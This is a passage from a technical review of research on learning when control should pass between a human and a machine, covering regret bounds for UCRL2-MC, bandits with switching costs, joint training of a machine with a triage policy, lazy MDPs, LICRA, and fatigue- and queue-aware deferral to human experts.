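The regret of UCRL2 also flattened, although the radius in the paper's pseudocode is too wide to explain this. With that radius, a confidence set would exclude nothing until one agent had been in control in one state about 158,000 times, and the whole run had only 200,000 steps. The simulations probably used narrower sets than the formulas give, or extra knowledge such as which next states are possible. If so, they show that optimistic learning works on this task, but with an algorithm that rules out possibilities sooner than the one the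 theorem covers.

This also matters for the comparison between ten teams. Balazadeh and colleagues paired the same machine with ten simulated humans, with noise levels drawn at random between 0 and 4. Over 5,000 drives per team, UCRL2-MC had much lower total regret than separate copies of UCRL2. Sharing data is a plausible reason, since the environment's counts came from 500,000 steps instead of 50,000. But for the same number of visits, the published radius for UCRL2 is also about 15 times as wide as the environment's radius in UCRL2-MC. If the simulation code used a similar ratio, some of the difference in regret comes from UCRL2's wider confidence sets. A fairer test would use equally tight sets for both algorithms and include a version of UCRL2-MC that doesn't share data.

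### RiverSwim

RiverSwim is a standard test of exploration. Six states lie in a row along a river, and the swimmer can go left with the current or right against it. Each step has a cost of 0.995 at the left end, 0 at the right end and 1 anywhere in between. The best policy is always to swim right. A learner that looks only at nearby costs stays at the left end, where the cost per step is 0.005 lower than in the middle, and never discovers the zero cost at the right end.

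In the main version each team has two agents. In every state, one swims right with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is random for each team. Balazadeh and colleagues ran 3 to 10 teams for 20,000 episodes, five times each, and then 100 teams for 10,000 episodes. UCRL2-MC had clearly lower regret than UCRL2 throughout.

One could not have predicted this from the ratio of UCRL2-MC's regret bound to UCRL2's. With six states, two actions and two agents, the ratio is 1.15 for three teams, 0.89 for ten and 0.68 for a hundred, so UCRL2-MC should have done slightly worse with three teams. In a single team of up to ten agents, UCRL2-MC also did better than UCRL2 as the team grew, although the two bounds are almost equal with ten agents. Both results favour UCRL2-MC, but they also show that the bounds are a poor guide to actual regret in small problems.

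Another experiment enlarged the action set to 16 by having the team plan up to four moves at once. One agent always swam right and the other always swam left. UCRL2-MC's regret rose relative to UCRL2's but stayed on the same scale. Balazadeh and colleagues suggest that only the actions agents take matter, and here they took 2 of the 16. A bound based on the actions taken would be lower for drivers with predictable habits.

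RiverSwim measures how fast an algorithm finds the better agent, not the value of switching between agents. Control and switching were free in all of these runs, so the best policy picks the agent that is more likely to swim right, except perhaps near the end of an episode, when the right end is out of reach and the other agent might save up to 0.005 per step. This policy is practically the same as using the better agent throughout, so a learner can at most match that agent. Of the two simulated tasks, only the driving one has a best policy that needs both agents.

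### When changing arms has a cost

Some well-known results on "switching costs" that seem to contradict a square-root bound concern a different problem. In that problem, a bandit learner incurs a cost for changing arms and is compared with the best single arm, which never switches. In the model of Balazadeh and colleagues, the learner is compared with the best policy, which may itself switch during every drive and incurs a cost for each switch, as the learner does.

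Dekel and colleagues study the *adversarial* version, in which an opponent fixes every arm's loss for every round beforehand, in any pattern, and each change of arm adds 1 to the loss. This switching penalty raises the growth of worst-case regret over T rounds from √T to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For 200,000 rounds, √T is about 450 and T^(2/3) is about 3,400.

A simple strategy explains the upper bound. It divides the rounds into blocks of length B and keeps the same arm within each block, so it switches at most T/B times. An ordinary bandit algorithm that treats each block as one round has a regret of about √(T/B) blocks, or √(TB) rounds. The sum of regret and switches, √(TB) + T/B, is smallest when B is about T^(1/3), which makes both terms about T^(2/3).

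To show that no learner can do much better, Dekel and colleagues construct losses that make the best arm hard to identify. All arms share a randomly fluctuating loss, and one arm's loss is always lower by a small amount ε. A learner that stays with one arm can't tell whether a low loss means that the arm is good or that the shared loss is low. It can learn about ε only by comparing losses before and after a switch, so it must incur switching costs to find the best arm.

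Dekel and colleagues derive each round's fluctuation by adding new noise to the value from an earlier round, and how far back they go varies. They find the earlier round by writing the current round's number in binary and changing its last 1 to 0, so round 180 starts from the value in round 176. This keeps the walk within the allowed range from 0 to 1, which an ordinary random walk, where each value is the previous one plus noise, would soon leave. It also means that each switch reveals only a small amount of information. If the fluctuation were independent in each round, the learner could stay with each arm for a while and compare averages, with few switches.

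The problem is hard because the learner sees only the loss of the arm it chooses. If it saw the losses of all arms in every round, it could achieve regret of order √T even with switching costs, because it would not have to switch in order to learn. The same paper also shows that any bandit algorithm with regret of order √T can be forced to make on the order of T switches, up to logarithmic factors.

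Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since found the exact rate up to constant factors. For K arms it is

min{ T, K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K) }

so the simple strategy of fixed blocks is not quite the best. Gan's algorithm makes a few switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to the losses just before and after them, where a comparison between arms is most reliable. It also makes short detours to other arms, more often after a high loss, to offset the errors that come from keeping one arm for a whole block. With two arms and 200,000 rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5, although unknown constants could change what that is worth in practice.

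UCRL2-MC avoids the T^(2/3) rate because the agents and the road follow fixed probabilities. Every step that the human drives in a state gives evidence about how she drives there, whether or not the machine has just been in control. This would no longer hold if her skill drifted arbitrarily. Dekel and colleagues show that bandits with switching costs are a special case of Markov decision processes with adversarial costs, so the T^(2/3) lower bound applies to those processes too. A square-root guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that behaviour stays the same, or at least changes only in a limited way.

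When each arm's rewards do come from a fixed distribution, the cost of switching almost disappears. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, derive the least regret that a learner can have in a given problem as T grows, provided that the learner does well in every problem of the same kind. For bandits whose arms either succeed or fail, it is log T times a sum over the inferior arms:

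Σ ( m* − m ) / kl(m, m*)

Here m is an arm's success rate, m* is the best arm's, and kl measures how easy it is to tell the two rates apart. If one arm succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, then over 200,000 rounds the learner needs about 600 trials of the worse arm to identify it as worse, which gives a regret of about 60.

The formula is the same with and without a cost for switching arms. Boone and Maillard call this surprising and recover a result that others first proved in 1988. A learner needs to try an inferior arm only about log T times, and it can group these trials into longer and longer runs, so switches become rare even compared with the trials.

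Despite this result, switching costs can still matter when a human and a machine share control. In the bandit, a good learner eventually stays with one arm, so it incurs switching costs only while it learns. A good switching policy for the car keeps handing over control whenever traffic changes, so it continues to incur them. The bandit result suggests only that the extra switches needed for learning may be a small part of the total in the long run.

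Growth of log T is also consistent with a √T bound. The log T rate describes regret on one fixed problem as T grows, while a worst-case bound must cover even problems in which the agents differ so little that T steps are barely enough to detect the difference.

### When changing the policy has a cost

A third kind of switching cost arises between episodes, when the designer replaces the whole policy. In medicine, experts may have to approve every new version of a treatment policy. This cost depends little on how often control changes hands. A switching policy that hands over control nine times in every drive doesn't incur it if the policy never changes, but revising the policy before each drive does, even if the machine always stays in control.

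UCRL2-MC replans before every drive, so it may change its policy up to 19,999 times in 20,000 drives. Its cost function doesn't penalize these changes. A car using it might hand over control at a different point each day.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of switching cost. The *global* cost is the number of episodes after which the policy changes at all, and the *local* cost is the number of entries in the policy's table that change. They study problems in which the transition probabilities and rewards depend linearly on d known features. Their algorithm keeps its policy until it has about twice as much information in some direction of the feature space as it had at the last update. UCRL2 uses the same idea to decide when to replan.

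The algorithm changes its policy at most about dH log K times, and its regret is of order √(d³H⁴K). Gao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero needs at least about dH/log d changes in the worst case. In the tabular case, each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA and the algorithm makes at most about SAH log K changes.

For the simulated car, with 3,750 pairs of state and previous agent, two agents to choose from and ten steps, SAH log K is about 743,000. This is far more than the number of drives, so the guarantee imposes no restriction. Like the regret bounds, it becomes useful only when the number of episodes is very large compared with the size of the table.

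With fewer updates, the learner also acts on older information. Gao and colleagues cite another method for tables that needs about H times as many updates but has a lower regret, of order √(SAH³K). A carmaker would have to weigh the effort of approving updates against the drawbacks of driving with an outdated policy.

In *To Switch or Not to Switch?*, Ma, Yang and Szabó (2024) consider a single update to a policy that has been in use for a long time. The designer has records of the old policy and may replace it once, without further trials. They value a new policy at its expected reward minus the cost of changing to it. This cost depends on how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. Global and local counts depend only on whether two policies differ, so under them a slight adjustment has the same cost as a complete reversal.

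Ordinarily, one policy is best from every starting state. When changing policies has a cost, however, the best replacement can depend on where the next episode starts, because the improvement may outweigh that cost from some starting states but not from others. For example, if a car already has a working switching policy, a better policy for heavy traffic might be worth installing for a driver who commutes through the city, but not for one who rarely meets another car.

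## Can the machine be trained together with the switching policy?

UCRL2-MC learns how the human and the machine behave but doesn't change either. Of the two, a carmaker can retrain only its software, and the software that drives best alone isn't always the best software to pair with a human driver. Researchers have trained a machine and a switching policy together in simulation, but their method isn't guaranteed to find the best pair. In two of three simulated settings, it did about as well as switching with a machine trained alone.

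### Why the best driver may be the wrong partner

Suppose that every drive includes one junction and one stretch of roadworks, and that the machine's program is too small to learn both well. Suppose also that neither control nor switching adds a penalty.

| | Cost at the junction | Cost at the roadworks | Total alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Machine trained on junctions | 0 | 3 | 3 |
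| Machine trained on roadworks | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the machine has to drive alone, the carmaker should train it on junctions, which gives a total cost of 3. But the human handles junctions almost as well as the trained machine, so a team gains little from that training. If the machine trains on roadworks instead and the human drives at the junction, the total cost is 1.

The best machine depends on which states the switching policy will give it, and the best switching policy depends on what the machine can do. Improving them in turn can fail. If the machine is trained on junctions, the best switching policy lets it drive throughout, because its cost at the roadworks is 3 and the human's is 4. Junctions are also the right thing to train on for a machine that drives throughout, so neither changes and the total cost stays at 3, when it could be 1.

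The example depends on the machine's limited capacity. In the model, the human's action depends only on the state, so a machine that had learned the best action in every state would never choose a worse action than the human. The switching policy would then use the human only to save control or switching costs.

For single predictions, joint training is already established. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with objectives for training the model and the deferral rule together. In a sequence of decisions, the model and the deferral rule also determine which states come up later, so they change the data on which the machine should train. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, for a human and a machine that share the driving.

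### The human as a fixed option

Straitouri and colleagues build on the *options framework*, in which a high-level policy chooses among sub-policies called options. An option normally picks all the actions until its own stopping rule ends it. Here the options are *interrupting*, which means the high-level policy can replace one at any step if another has become better. The two options are the human and the machine, and the high-level policy is the switching policy, which they call the triage policy. Unlike in the usual framework, one option, the human, is fixed, so training can change only the machine.

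The expected cost of giving control to agent d in state s is

Q(s, d) = c_c(d) + Σ_a p_d(a|s) · q(s, a)

where q(s, a) is the environment cost of action a plus the expected cost of the rest of the drive. The switching policy picks the agent with the lower Q, but with a small probability ε/2 it picks the other one, in order to explore. This rule uses only the current state. It ignores who acted last and has no switching cost c_x, so ten handovers cost the same as one if each agent drives equally many steps.

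The *actor-critic* method trains the machine's policy p_M (the actor) together with an estimate of Q (the critic). The switching policy needs no separate training because it follows from the critic.

### Stage one: records of the human driving alone

An untrained machine shouldn't practise on a real road, so the first stage uses only records of the human's own drives. It adjusts the machine's parameters θ to lower the team's expected cost, averaged over the states in the records. The slope of that cost is

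Σ_s m(s) · Σ_a [ ∂p_M(a|s)/∂θ ] · q(s, a)

The inner sum is the effect of changing the machine's behaviour in state s once. The weight m(s) is how often the machine would act in s if the team took over at the recorded states. States that the human will handle should have little or no weight, so the machine's capacity goes to the states where the team needs it. The switching policy also changes with θ, but Straitouri and colleagues show that this adds nothing to the slope, because a tiny change in θ affects the choice of agent only where both are equally good.

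The records show how often the human reached each state, and the team would reach some states more often and others less. The method corrects for this with the ratio

ϱ_t = (probability that the team takes action a_t) / (probability that the human takes it)

If the switching policy would leave the human in control, the ratio is 1. If it would give the machine control, and the machine would steer left 80% of the time where the human does so 20% of the time, each recorded left turn has a ratio of 4, and the states that follow count four times as much. The ratios multiply along a drive, so three such turns in a row give a factor of 64, and a few unusual drives can dominate the training.

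The published weights contain an error that matters for capacity. The proof in the appendix implies that the weight in each state should be the running sum

F_t = 1 + ϱ_{t−1} · F_{t−1}

multiplied by d_t, which is 1 if the machine would have control and 0 otherwise. The theorem and the pseudocode instead use M_t = d_t + ϱ_{t−1} · M_{t−1}. If the machine acts at the first step and the human at the second, M is still positive at the second step, so the machine trains on a state in which it never acts. The algorithm already calculates F_t for the critic, so the correction is easy to make.

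The ratio also requires the human to have sometimes taken, in each state, every action that the team might take there. Records of a driver who never brakes on ice contain no evidence about braking on ice. The simulated human in the experiments always takes an action that looks best to it, so many state-action pairs are missing from the records. Neural networks can fill such gaps by generalising from similar states, but the theory doesn't cover that. The theory also assumes that the human's action probabilities are known exactly, and the experiments used the true probabilities.

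### Stage two: driving together

Records of solo drives can't show how a person drives just after a handover. Straitouri and colleagues expect switching to make human driving worse in ways that are hard to predict, so in the second stage the human and the machine share real drives. The critic learns from the costs that follow each choice of agent, including the costs of any mistakes the human makes when taking over. The actor learns only from steps where the machine has control.

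The printed update rule multiplies each adjustment by v(s), the expected remaining cost from state s. This value is the same whichever action the machine took, so the adjustments cancel on average. The experiments instead used c_e(s, a) + v(s′) − v(s), which is positive if the action turned out worse than expected and negative if it turned out better, so the machine can learn which actions to favour.

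Straitouri and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the critic's estimates converge in stage one if the switching policy stays fixed and the critic is linear in a set of features. In the actual method, the switching policy changes with the critic, and both networks are nonlinear. Straitouri and colleagues say a convergence analysis of the whole algorithm would be a breakthrough. Even a method that converges could settle on a pair like the one with the machine trained on junctions.

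### The driving simulation

The test used the three-lane road from the other simulations, with the same costs for grass, stones and cars. Each drive had 20 steps, and the state included the current cell and the next six rows. Stage one used 60,000 solo drives by the simulated human. Stage two added 100,000 shared drives (137 years' worth at two drives a day) in the first two scenarios and 200,000 in the third.

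The human looked only one row ahead and mistook some cells for clear road. The machine could look further ahead, but in two scenarios it also had a blind spot.

| Scenario | Human's blind spot | Machine's blind spot | Control cost per step | Machine's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | cars | grass | none | about 45% |
| II | cars | none | machine 1, human 0 | about 25% |
| III | grass, plus cars at the moment of a switch | stones | machine 0, human 1 | not reported |

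Straitouri and colleagues compared their method with the human alone, with a machine trained in the same two stages but always in control, and with a baseline called FixSwitch. FixSwitch learns when to switch, but its machine trains only on records of the human driving, as if it would drive alone, and then stays fixed. They tested every method on 1,000 new drives.

In Scenarios I and II, joint training produced a better team than either agent alone, but FixSwitch did about as well. These scenarios therefore show the value of switching, which is also available with a fixed machine. They are also a weak test of the argument about capacity. The machine in Scenario I could not see grass however it was trained, so learning about grass never competed with learning about something else for its capacity. A better test would use a small network that could learn to handle either hazard but not both.

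Joint training beat FixSwitch only in Scenario III. In one sample drive, FixSwitch gave control to the human because the machine couldn't detect a stone ahead. The human was inattentive at the moment of the switch and steered into a car. The jointly trained team kept the machine in control.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of training the machine, for two reasons. First, FixSwitch's machine stopped learning before the 200,000 shared drives, while the other machine kept learning during them. Second, the state left out the previous agent, d⁻, so neither switching policy could tell whether the human had just taken over. If the state included d⁻, even a team with a fixed machine could learn that the first step after a handover is dangerous. Straitouri and colleagues ran each scenario only once, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

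### A fee for departing from a default policy

In Scenario II, the human drives by default and the machine incurs a penalty of 1 for each step it takes. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) studied the general case in *Lazy-MDPs*. They start with an ordinary Markov decision process and add a *lazy action*, which leaves the choice to a fixed default policy. Every other action incurs a penalty η. The result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so a standard learning algorithm can learn when to take control and which actions to take at the same time.

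If the default policy is a human's, then c_c is η for the machine and 0 for the human, and c_x is 0. The best policy takes control exactly when the *lazy gap*, the difference between the best action's value and the average value of the default policy's actions, exceeds η. In the earlier example with clear road to the left, grass ahead and a car to the right, the best action costs 0, and the average environment cost was 0.8 for the good driver and 2.6 for the weak one. If later steps don't matter, these averages are the lazy gaps, so with η = 1 the machine takes over only from the weak driver.

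The lazy gap is never negative, because an average can't exceed the best value. If human steps had a cost and machine steps were free, a machine that learned the best actions would therefore never hand control to the human. Involving the expert also has a cost in the method of Joshi and colleagues, but handing over can still be worthwhile because the machine's treatment policy is given in advance and may be worse than the expert in some states.

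Jacq and colleagues prove that the optimal policy has this threshold form and that repeated updates converge to its values. They also show that the machine never takes control if η is at least the largest lazy gap, calculated with the default policy making all later choices. A carmaker could estimate this limit before training the machine if it knew what would happen after anyone at the wheel took a single action different from the default policy's.

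In a grid world with three rivers, the default policy moved perfectly on land and at random on the bridges, and the learned policy took control only on the bridges. In the Atari games, the default policy pressed buttons at random. A standard learning algorithm stayed close to its usual score in Gravitar while controlling fewer than 10% of steps, and it doubled its usual score in Frostbite when the penalty for intervening was low.

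An experiment in a small maze suggests why a fee can help. An apple worth 0.1 lay near the start, and a larger reward lay behind a locked door. Without a fee, the learner settled for the apple. With η = 0.03, it acted at random for longer stretches, found the key and reached the larger reward. With η = 0.05, it never took control. But random exploration is useful only when mistakes are harmless. Also, none of the experiments used a human as the default.

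### A price or a budget for every action

*Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) presents LICRA (Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm), which learns two policies. One proposes an action, and the other decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. LICRA is designed for problems in which every action has a cost, such as trades with a transaction fee or braking that wears out a car.

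The penalty c(s, a) resembles c_c for the machine, except that it may depend on the state and on the size of the action. There is again no c_x, so acting on two steps in a row incurs the penalty twice. Doing nothing also differs from handing control to a person, who will act. To include a human, the modeller could replace the effects of doing nothing with the average effects of the human's actions. The problem would then be nearly the same as a lazy Markov decision process.

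| | Cost per human or default step | Cost per machine step | Cost per handover | Machine learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balazadeh and colleagues | c_c(H) | c_c(M) | c_x | no |
| Straitouri and colleagues | c_c(H) | c_c(M) | none | yes |
| Jacq and colleagues | 0 | η | none | yes |
| Mguni and colleagues | 0 | c(s, a) | none | yes |

Without a handover cost, control could switch too often in practice. Jacq and colleagues note that learned options tend to shrink until each lasts a single action, which in a car would mean constant handovers. A designer could add the handover cost c_x as described earlier, but none of these three papers tests this.

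LICRA can also limit the machine to a budget of at most n actions. This budget works like the limit on human steps described earlier, except that exceeding it incurs a large penalty.

Mguni and colleagues prove that a version of LICRA based on Q-learning, which updates a table of action values after each step, converges to the best pair of policies. This version avoids the trap in the junction example because a full table has no capacity limit. With a linear approximation instead of a table, the learned values still converge, but their error can be up to (1 − γ²)^(−1/2) times the smallest error that the approximation allows, where γ is the discount factor applied to each later step. The experiments used γ = 0.99, for which the multiple is about 7. Neither result covers the neural networks used in the main experiments.

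These are the average final scores, where higher is better. PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms, and LICRA can use either to decide when to act.

| Task | LICRA with PPO | LICRA with SAC | PPO alone | SAC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing with a fee per trade | 26.40 | – | 19.60 | – |
| Motorway driving with costly acceleration and braking | 2.63 | 1.75 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 58.84 | 98.03 | 49.77 | 61.20 |

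LICRA beat the matching standard algorithm in every case, although LICRA with PPO did slightly worse than SAC alone in the landing task. In another test, where a car had to stop within a given part of a lane, LICRA's advantage was largest when that part was 10% of the lane and shrank as the part grew. Learning when to act separately from how to act therefore seems most useful when few states call for action. The separation also helped in the landing task when actions carried no penalty, so avoiding penalties isn't its only benefit.

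### Later work

Later papers build on the idea of learning when to act. *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024) extends LICRA's framework to games. *All Language Models Large and Small* (2024) describes a switching policy that learns in which states to call a larger language model instead of a quicker one.

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a machine and a step-by-step switching policy together for a human partner, although such work could easily appear under another name, such as deferral or delegation. Li and colleagues cite evidence that agents that do well alone, or with copies of themselves, may coordinate poorly with people, so joint training may well be needed.

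Some recent work leaves every decision to the human. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), AI narrows the set of actions a person can choose from. *Should I stay or should I show?* proposes a policy for choosing what information the person sees. Since neither kind of machine takes actions, each would need to be trained for its effect on human choices.

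## Does the theory hold for real people?

UCRL2-MC assumes that a driver's action probabilities depend only on the state, even if she took the wheel a second ago. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, and in their conclusion they concede that people often violate it.

The traffic example with c_x = 1 shows what can go wrong. In heavy traffic, the machine's cost is 3 per step and the human's is 1.2. Suppose the human's cost there is 1 higher on her first step after taking over, because she needs a moment to see what is around her. UCRL2-MC pools all her steps in heavy traffic. If the car hands over whenever traffic is heavy, she drives an average of 0.52 steps per drive, of which 0.36 are first steps, so its estimate of her cost per step settles at 1.2 + 0.36/0.52 ≈ 1.89.

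| Human in heavy traffic | Real cost | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First step after taking over | 2.2 | 1.89 |
| Later steps | 1.2 | 1.89 |

At the last step, the pooled estimate of a handover's cost is 1.89 + 1 = 2.89, just below the machine's 3, so the car hands over. The real cost is 3.2, or 0.2 more than the machine's, which adds an average of 0.032 per drive. More data won't correct the error because every such handover is included in the same misleading average. Regret therefore grows linearly, reaching 640 after 20,000 drives.

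### Letting behaviour depend on who acted last

Balazadeh and colleagues allow for a repair that gives the human two sets of probabilities, p_H(a|s, M) for the step after the machine had control and p_H(a|s, H) for all other steps. The algorithm keeps separate counts and confidence sets for each. In the example, it would learn both 2.2 and 1.2 and stop handing over at the last step.

The repair multiplies the agents' part of the table by |D|. For the simulated car, that part grows from 11,250 probabilities to 22,500, while the environment's 10.5 million stay as they are. In the regret bound, the number of combinations to learn rises from |S||D| to |S||D|², so the agents' term becomes

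L · √( |A||S||D|² · T )

which is √|D| times as large as before, or 1.41 times for a team of two. This raises the whole bound for one simulated car by only about 1%, or 8% in the tighter version from the proof. It matters more for a fleet, since the agents' term is the part that other drivers' data can't reduce.

A more practical difficulty is that takeovers are rare. After 100,000 steps, the algorithm would still plan as if the driver might take over flawlessly in any state where it had recorded fewer than 48 takeovers.

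In the traffic example, where nobody's actions affect the traffic, a designer can leave the driver's probabilities alone and add the cost of a bad first step to the switching cost c_x. On the three-lane road, a clumsy first step can leave the car in the wrong lane, and it does more harm among other cars than on an empty road. The switching cost can't represent that difference because it depends only on the two agents, but p_H(a|s, M) can because it also depends on the state s.

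The repair also preserves the guarantee that the best switching policy is never worse than the better agent acting alone. A human who drives the whole way never takes over from the machine, so p_H(a|s, H) describes all her driving. "Always human" is therefore still an available policy.

### What one remembered step leaves out

Remembering only the previous agent doesn't capture a driver who tires over many steps, or whose attention drifts further the longer the machine drives.

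Adding a count to the state can capture some of this. If the human's probabilities depend on how many steps she has already driven, from 0 to 9 in a ten-step drive, her part of the table becomes ten times as large and the agents' term of the bound about 2.3 times as large. The environment's confidence sets again stay the same, because the count rises by exactly 1 whenever she drives and so doesn't have to be learned. This is an advantage of separating the agents from the environment. Over an hour of one-second steps, though, the count would reach 3,600, and the designer would have to group it into a few levels.

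Skill and trust are harder to include in the model. A driver's skill may fade over months in which the machine does most of the driving, so a policy that is best for each drive can be bad over the following years. She may also hesitate after the machine makes a mistake, and the model has no sensor for how much she trusts it. If such changes follow no stable pattern, the square-root guarantee no longer applies.

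### Putting numbers on a takeover

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues give no measurements to support a switching cost. At the 0.1 per switch used in the 2022 driving simulations, twenty handovers are penalized as much as one cell of grass, and a hundred as much as a collision.

To replace such a number with evidence, a researcher would have to observe the same drivers in the same situations, once just after a takeover and once after they had been driving for a while. Any extra collisions and swerves just after a takeover belong in p_H(a|s, M), and only the added effort or annoyance belongs in c_x. Including the extra collisions in both would count them twice. Reaction time is harder to fit into the repaired model, which represents the effect of a takeover for only one step. If a step lasts one second and a driver needs three seconds to reorient herself, the takeover affects three steps.

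Researchers who model people whose performance varies mostly cite figures about time on task. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, which raised false alarms from about 17 to 28 per 100 healthy women. Such a decline could justify a control cost that rises with time, or a workload count in the state, but a carmaker couldn't use it to estimate the cost of a handover.

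### An expert who tires

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) includes the human expert's accumulated workload in the state. Its method, FALCON, decides whether a classifier or the expert will label each image in a series. The state is (x, ρ), where x is the current image and ρ is the number of images the expert has already handled, so ρ rises by 1 only when FALCON defers to the expert.

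The expert's accuracy w(ρ) first rises as she warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. With one set of example values from the paper, in a session of 100 images, accuracy climbs from 0.9 to 1 over the first five images and afterwards follows

w(ρ) = 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + exp[0.1 · (ρ − 37.5)])

Suppose a machine labels 85% of images correctly and all images are equally hard for it. The expert should work until her accuracy drops to the machine's, which happens after 37 images. The team then gets about 88 of the 100 images right, compared with 85 for the machine alone and 81 for the expert alone. If she never tired and stayed at 90%, she should label every image. Fatigue can therefore explain why a team beats both of its members. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, dividing the work improved on the better of the two when the expert tired, but not when she was accurate and nearly constant.

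FALCON learns its policy by trial and error in simulation. It keeps the expert's workload within set limits by raising a penalty for sending her images when she gets too many and adding a reward for it when she gets too few. This amounts to adjusting the control cost c_c automatically.

On four image collections, Zhang and colleagues compared methods by their average accuracy over all divisions of the work, from all-human to all-machine. FALCON's lead over the best competing method ranged from 0.9 points on slides of colon tissue (84.1 against 83.2) to 3 points on everyday objects (74.0 against 71.0).

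It is less clear that FALCON does better because it manages fatigue. In the simulation, the expert's chance of being right depends only on ρ, not on the image, so her expected number of correct answers is the same whichever 37 images she gets and whenever she gets them. If two methods defer the same number of images per session, any difference between them must come from which images the machine keeps and how well it labels them.

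One result doesn't fit this. Without retraining for the new experts, FALCON's lead over a method that ignores fatigue grew from 2.5 points with a nearly constant expert to 7.8 with one who tired quickly. Neither method had data on the expert's errors, so each should have deferred the same images regardless of the expert, and the lead should have stayed about the same.

Nearly all the evidence is simulated. As a check, Zhang and colleagues took a published curve showing that radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, and gave their simulated expert the same decline on the colon slides. FALCON still did best, but no radiologist worked with it.

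### Learning from recent results

Mou and colleagues don't assume a particular fatigue curve. Their deferral rule uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives the current case and the expert's most recent known result, right or wrong. Results are available only for cases that the system passed to her.

"Learning When to Switch Control Between a Human and a Machine in Markov Decision Processes" tests its rule on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using three simulated experts whose accuracy over 50 images followed the records of real annotators. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, the new rule raised the team's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The paper then replays 200 real answers from each annotator and finds gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain is too small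 to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

Most of the gain came from knowing how accurate the expert usually is at each point in a session. Withholding all feedback about her results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when she departed from the usual pattern. For one annotator, feedback added 0.58 points during a temporary 15-percentage-point drop in accuracy that was absent from the training data.

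On chest X-rays, the improvement looks larger. The average probability that the system scores a case with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. But Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the measured decline in radiologists' performance over a working week so that the methods would differ visibly. The result therefore shows that the rule can follow a strong drift in performance, but it doesn't measure how much a hospital would gain from using the rule.

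Their expert's accuracy changes over time whether or not she is working, so deferring a case to her now doesn't affect how well she does later. The system can still decide each case separately by comparing her current chance of being right with the machine's. FALCON's expert tires only from the cases she handles, so the system has to plan ahead. A real person's accuracy probably depends on both the passage of time and the cases they have handled.

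A system that gets feedback only after it defers also has the same problem as the greedy driver-assignment method. If it stops consulting a tired expert, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

### An expert with a queue

Experts can be too busy to review a question right away, even if they never tire. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can send any of them to a queue for human review. The state consists of the number of questions waiting, b, and the model's confidence level. A wrong answer costs c_e, a review costs c_exp, and each waiting question costs c_hold per round. The best policy defers a question when the model's expected error cost exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes.

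In their experiments these costs were 1, 0.25 and 0.03, and the reviewers finished a question in 35% of rounds. Without a queue, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 75%. In the last round, their formulas give these thresholds instead:

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

Only completed reviews reveal the model's accuracy at each confidence level. The algorithm therefore assumes the lowest plausible accuracy, so it defers to reviewers more when it has little data. This is a form of optimism about the reviewers, and it prevents the system from trusting the model too early and then never collecting the reviews that would correct the mistake. With K confidence levels and T rounds, regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. On medical exam questions, where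 the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, a rule that treated confidence as accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the algorithm.

Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, so in their model a long queue delays answers but never causes mistakes. All three models also allocate separate cases, where the answer to one doesn't affect what the next one is. Unlike a question in a queue, a car approaching a bend keeps changing while it waits. If one remote operator looked after many cars, the state would need to include how many were waiting for her and what each was doing in the meantime.

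### Tests with people

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* reports the largest human experiment on a continuing task, though the experiment didn't switch control between human and machine. In it, 1,600 paid participants each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At every step the player chose one burning tile to extinguish, while the fire spread at random from the others. A trained program rated all the burning tiles, and the player could pick only from those rated close to the best one.

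A number ε between 0 and 1 sets how close a tile must come to the program's top-ranked tile for the player to be allowed to pick it. At 1 the player may pick any burning tile, and near 0 only the top-ranked tile remains. These extremes are the human alone and (almost exactly) the machine alone, so the best setting can't do worse on average than either. The same reasoning applies to the best switching policy.

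With ε around 0.1, players with help scored 29.65% better than players without it and 2.31% better than the program alone. The score is roughly minus the number of tiles lost. The program was much better than the unaided players, so most of the first gain comes from following it closely. The 2.31% gain is the evidence that people added something. It may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same games to find the best ε and to measure its benefit.

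This design is an alternative to switching rather than a test of it. The player acts at every step, so no handover can catch her unprepared, but she also can't rest. A commuter who wants to steer for only half the journey gains nothing from a system that needs her at every bend, however few options it leaves her. The choice between the two designs depends on whether human effort or the moment of handover is the greater burden, and the game measured neither.

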